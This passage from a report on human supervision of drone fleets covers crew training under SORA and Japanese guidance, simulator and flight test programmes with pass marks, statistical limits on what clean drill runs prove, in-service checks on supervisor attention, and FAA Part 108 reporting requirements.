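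Under the SORA, the company must meet OSO 9, on crew training, at medium robustness, so it needs a written syllabus and has to train people in both theory and practice. It doesn't need an outside body to validate the syllabus or check the crew's competence, because that is required only at high robustness. Under OSO 17, on fitness, the company defines suitable duty and rest times itself, so a European authority might ask why it chose those figures.

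Neither system specifically requires practice with several emergencies at once. Under Japan's guidance, however, pilots should be able to cope with simultaneous faults and should train with a gradually increasing number of drones.

Research offers some guidance on training but does not specify how many hours are needed. ASSURE's modelling supported passing an aircraft in trouble to a second supervisor, so both supervisors need to practise the handover. The Wing pilots improved between their two trials, which is weak evidence that even one rehearsal helps.

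*Oregon Adds Public Drone Training Framework* (Ryan, 2026) describes a state training template that combines written tests and practical evaluations with emergency drills and exercises in keeping aircraft apart. The power company could use this format, starting trainees on single faults with five simulated quadcopters, moving to two faults at once with ten, and finishing with a storm or an outage affecting all twenty. Trainees should also practise responding when a drone falls on a road, including whom to call. TTD wants flight coordinators to learn how fire departments and other emergency services organise their response, which would make that call more useful.

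### A test programme, in order

The programme starts with a task analysis, which lists everything the supervisor has to notice, decide and do, and the deadline for each item. If a storm arrives early, for example, the supervisor has to notice the warning, send home every quadcopter that can reach its dock, and choose a landing place for each of the others before its battery runs low. If a person can't finish a task by its deadline, the company has to automate the task or reduce the number of aircraft, because training won't fix the problem.

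The scenarios for simulation come from the same list. Testers should use the real control software and inject failures without warning, for example by cutting links, raising the wind or sending a false report. Some failures should come in pairs, since a motor fault during a network outage is easy to overlook. Others should follow an uneventful hour. The company can't run every drill that way because it takes too long, but without some long drills it will only have tested people who are already alert.

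The company should also test with more aircraft per supervisor than it wants to use. If supervisors cope with 20 aircraft but fail with 22, a slightly worse day could overwhelm them, whereas still coping with 26 would leave some margin.

Flight trials come last and could start with five drones per supervisor, then move to 10, 13 and 20. They need approval like any other flights, so the company should ask for the whole sequence in one application, with conditions for each step. A second qualified person watches every trial and intervenes if the supervisor misses something, and each intervention counts as a failure. Testers can imitate an outage by blocking commands in the software, with a switch that restores them immediately. They should then repeat the drill in the simulator. If people take 8 seconds to notice a problem in the simulator and 20 in the control room, the simulator results are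 too optimistic.

The pass marks below are illustrative, and none comes from a regulator.

| Measure | How to take it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first sign on the screen until the supervisor opens or names the right aircraft | 10 seconds or less for 95% of urgent alerts |
| Time to correct command | From turning to an aircraft until it confirms the right order | Average of 45 seconds or less, with every order before its deadline |
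| Missed alerts | Urgent alerts that get no response before the deadline | None |
| Wrong-aircraft commands | Orders that go to an aircraft the supervisor did not intend | None that are irreversible; otherwise fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Response after a quiet spell | Time to notice an unannounced change after at least 50 uneventful minutes | 60 seconds or less for every supervisor |
| Arrival of the second person | From an unannounced call until that person can give orders | Four minutes or less every time |

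The time to correct command determines how many aircraft one supervisor can handle. With a 10-minute battery reserve, a supervisor who averages 45 seconds per aircraft can deal with 13, but one who averages 60 seconds can deal with only 10. The company should measure this time during the fleet-wide drills, because people may work faster or slower under pressure.

The company should require more evidence to raise the ratio of drones to supervisors than to lower it. It might move to the next ratio after its supervisors have passed every mark at that ratio in the simulator and flown 40 hours at the current one without missing an urgent alert. One missed urgent alert, or one irreversible command to the wrong aircraft, should send it back a step until it finds the cause. A major change to the control software should also send it back a step. The company should step back even when a mistake did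 no damage, because this takes only some extra staff time. If it waits for a second miss to confirm the problem, that miss might come during a real storm.

### What a clean run of drills can prove

Suppose a supervisor fails a fraction *p* of emergency drills, where failing means that at least one aircraft passes its deadline without a safe order. The chance of *n* clean drills in a row is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

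The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean drills, the company can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, but it can't claim a stricter limit. EASA's figure of 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control follows the same rule.

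| Clean drills | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time at 20 minutes a drill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 60 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |

Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the emergency happens. If 100 similar companies each have a fleet-wide outage every ten years, there are ten outages a year. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, supervisors would mishandle one outage every ten years. After only 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, which would mean more than one mishandled outage a year.

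A company can plan a longer trial that allows for failures. A trial of 473 drills with one failure, or 628 with two, supports the same 1 per cent limit as 300 with none. But a company that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 clean drills in a row, even if its true failure rate is above 1 per cent. A regulator should therefore ask how many drills the company ran in total, including the ones it abandoned. If the company changed the software after a failure, restarting the count is correct, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

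The rule also assumes that the drills are independent. If six supervisors do 50 drills each, the results apply only to those six people. Fifty drills without a failure put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on each person's failure rate. Even if all six prove suitable, that result is compatible with 39 per cent of future recruits being unsuitable, so every new supervisor needs their own drills. The scenarios also have to vary, because repeating the same one mainly tests whether people remember it.

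### Why a million routine flights prove so little

An operator may prefer to offer its flight history as evidence. Suppose the power company has completed a million half-hour flights, always with twenty quadcopters in the air:

1,000,000 × 0.5 hours ÷ 20 = 25,000 hours of supervising a full fleet

At one network outage per 10,000 hours, the operator's supervisors would have faced two or three outages. Even if they had handled three perfectly, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 63 per cent. The million flights are excellent evidence that the quadcopters work on ordinary days, when the supervisor has little to do, but almost no evidence of how well supervisors perform when every aircraft needs help.

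Collecting 300 real outages would take three million flight hours, or 3,000 years for a company that flies 1,000 hours a year. Companies have to use drills instead, even though drills overstate how well supervisors perform, because the supervisors know they are being tested. Running several unannounced drills during ordinary simulator shifts reduces this bias but can't remove it.

### Checks once the service is running

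After the tests, supervisors may get used to acknowledging alerts without reading them, and the company might not notice for months because nearly all the flights still go well. The control station's log can reveal this in several ways:

- Supervisors acknowledge alerts faster than anyone could read them. A dozen words take about three seconds, so a cluster of acknowledgements under one second is a bad sign.
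- The photographs attached to alerts stay unopened.
- Supervisors release whole batches of aircraft without looking at a dock that reported a missing reading.
- Interventions become rarer during each shift. If supervisors stop eight camera moves per 1,000 in the first hour and one per 1,000 in the last, the quadcopters probably haven't improved since breakfast.

A low intervention rate is hard to interpret, since it can mean good automation or an inattentive supervisor. Test alerts can help separate the two. Once a shift, the software could show a photograph with a known crack, or a simulated aircraft drifting off its route, and record the supervisor's response. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. If a supervisor saw one test alert in each of 250 shifts a year and missed none, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound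 on their miss rate for that kind of alert would be 1.2 per cent.

The software must never show a test alert while a real problem is open, and it should label the alert as a test as soon as the supervisor responds. If test alerts outnumber real ones, supervisors may start to assume that every alert is a test. Managers should avoid punishing people for poor figures, or supervisors will learn to keep every photograph open for three seconds to improve their figures, whether or not they examine it.

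Someone has to act on the results, and a safety management system is meant to ensure that. Part 108 would require one only from certificate holders. For a permit holder, a monthly review of waits, missed test alerts and cancelled commands could be enough, provided that the person running it can lower the ratio of drones to operators without the sales department's approval.

### What regulators would learn from the reports

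The proposed Part 108 would require operators to send the FAA aggregate flight data at least monthly and to report certain events within 10 days, according to Pilot Institute. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) lists these events as unplanned or precautionary landings, security breaches, data service failures, and anything that causes more than $500 of property damage. Operators would also have to keep staff training records.

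Cybersecurity incidents have a shorter deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* explains that operators would have to report an incident within 96 hours if it causes loss of control of an aircraft or gives someone unauthorised access to the operator's networks. The 96 hours run from when the incident happens, not from when the operator discovers it, so if the power company took five days to find an intruder in its control software, it would already have missed the deadline.

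These reports would reveal much more than those required by the current Part 107 rule, which requires an accident report only for a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. EU operators must report safety-related occurrences to their national authority.

Precautionary landings are worth reporting, but the reporting requirement could discourage them. A supervisor who lands twenty quadcopters before a storm might create twenty reports, while one who risks flying them home and succeeds creates none. A single report for all landings with the same cause would take less work and give the FAA more information, because it would show that the whole fleet was affected at once.

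The control room also needs to be told quickly when a data service goes down. If the service that supplies traffic information fails, the screen may look as if no aircraft are nearby. The American Gas Association and its partners want these services to notify affected operators promptly, and the power company should put that in its contract whether or not the FAA requires it.

The main gap is information about interventions that worked. If a supervisor stops a quadcopter ten metres from a wire, the flight may continue normally and meet none of the criteria on Roberson and colleagues' list. The same is true if an urgent alert goes unanswered for three minutes and the aircraft happens to recover by itself. Pilot Institute expects near-misses to be reportable, which might cover the first case if the final rule defines "near-miss" broadly.

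What regulators publish doesn't fill this gap. The FAA's posted waivers give the conditions for flying several aircraft, but not how often the pilots had to intervene. The NTSB's reports on the Arizona crane collisions give the timing of the flights to the second, but don't describe what Amazon's staff saw on their screens. Neither source can be used to compare a 1:20 service with a 1:5 one.

The lack of figures on interventions also limits what the FAA can do with its data. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) includes plans to use data to concentrate resources on higher-risk operations and to create a specialised inspector workforce. Without those figures, a service with inattentive supervisors that avoided incidents for a year by luck would look safer than a careful one that reported six precautionary landings.

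Pilots and operators disagree about how much to publish. AOPA (2025), which lists concerns shared by crewed-aviation groups, asks for public access to the data on drone operations and incidents behind the proposed rule. The energy associations want less burdensome reporting that doesn't expose sensitive sites. Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to, because people can judge human oversight without knowing where those sites are. The FAA could publish monthly totals for each ratio, covering hours flown, urgent alerts, missed alerts, commands that overrode the automation, and emergencies that affected several aircraft at once.
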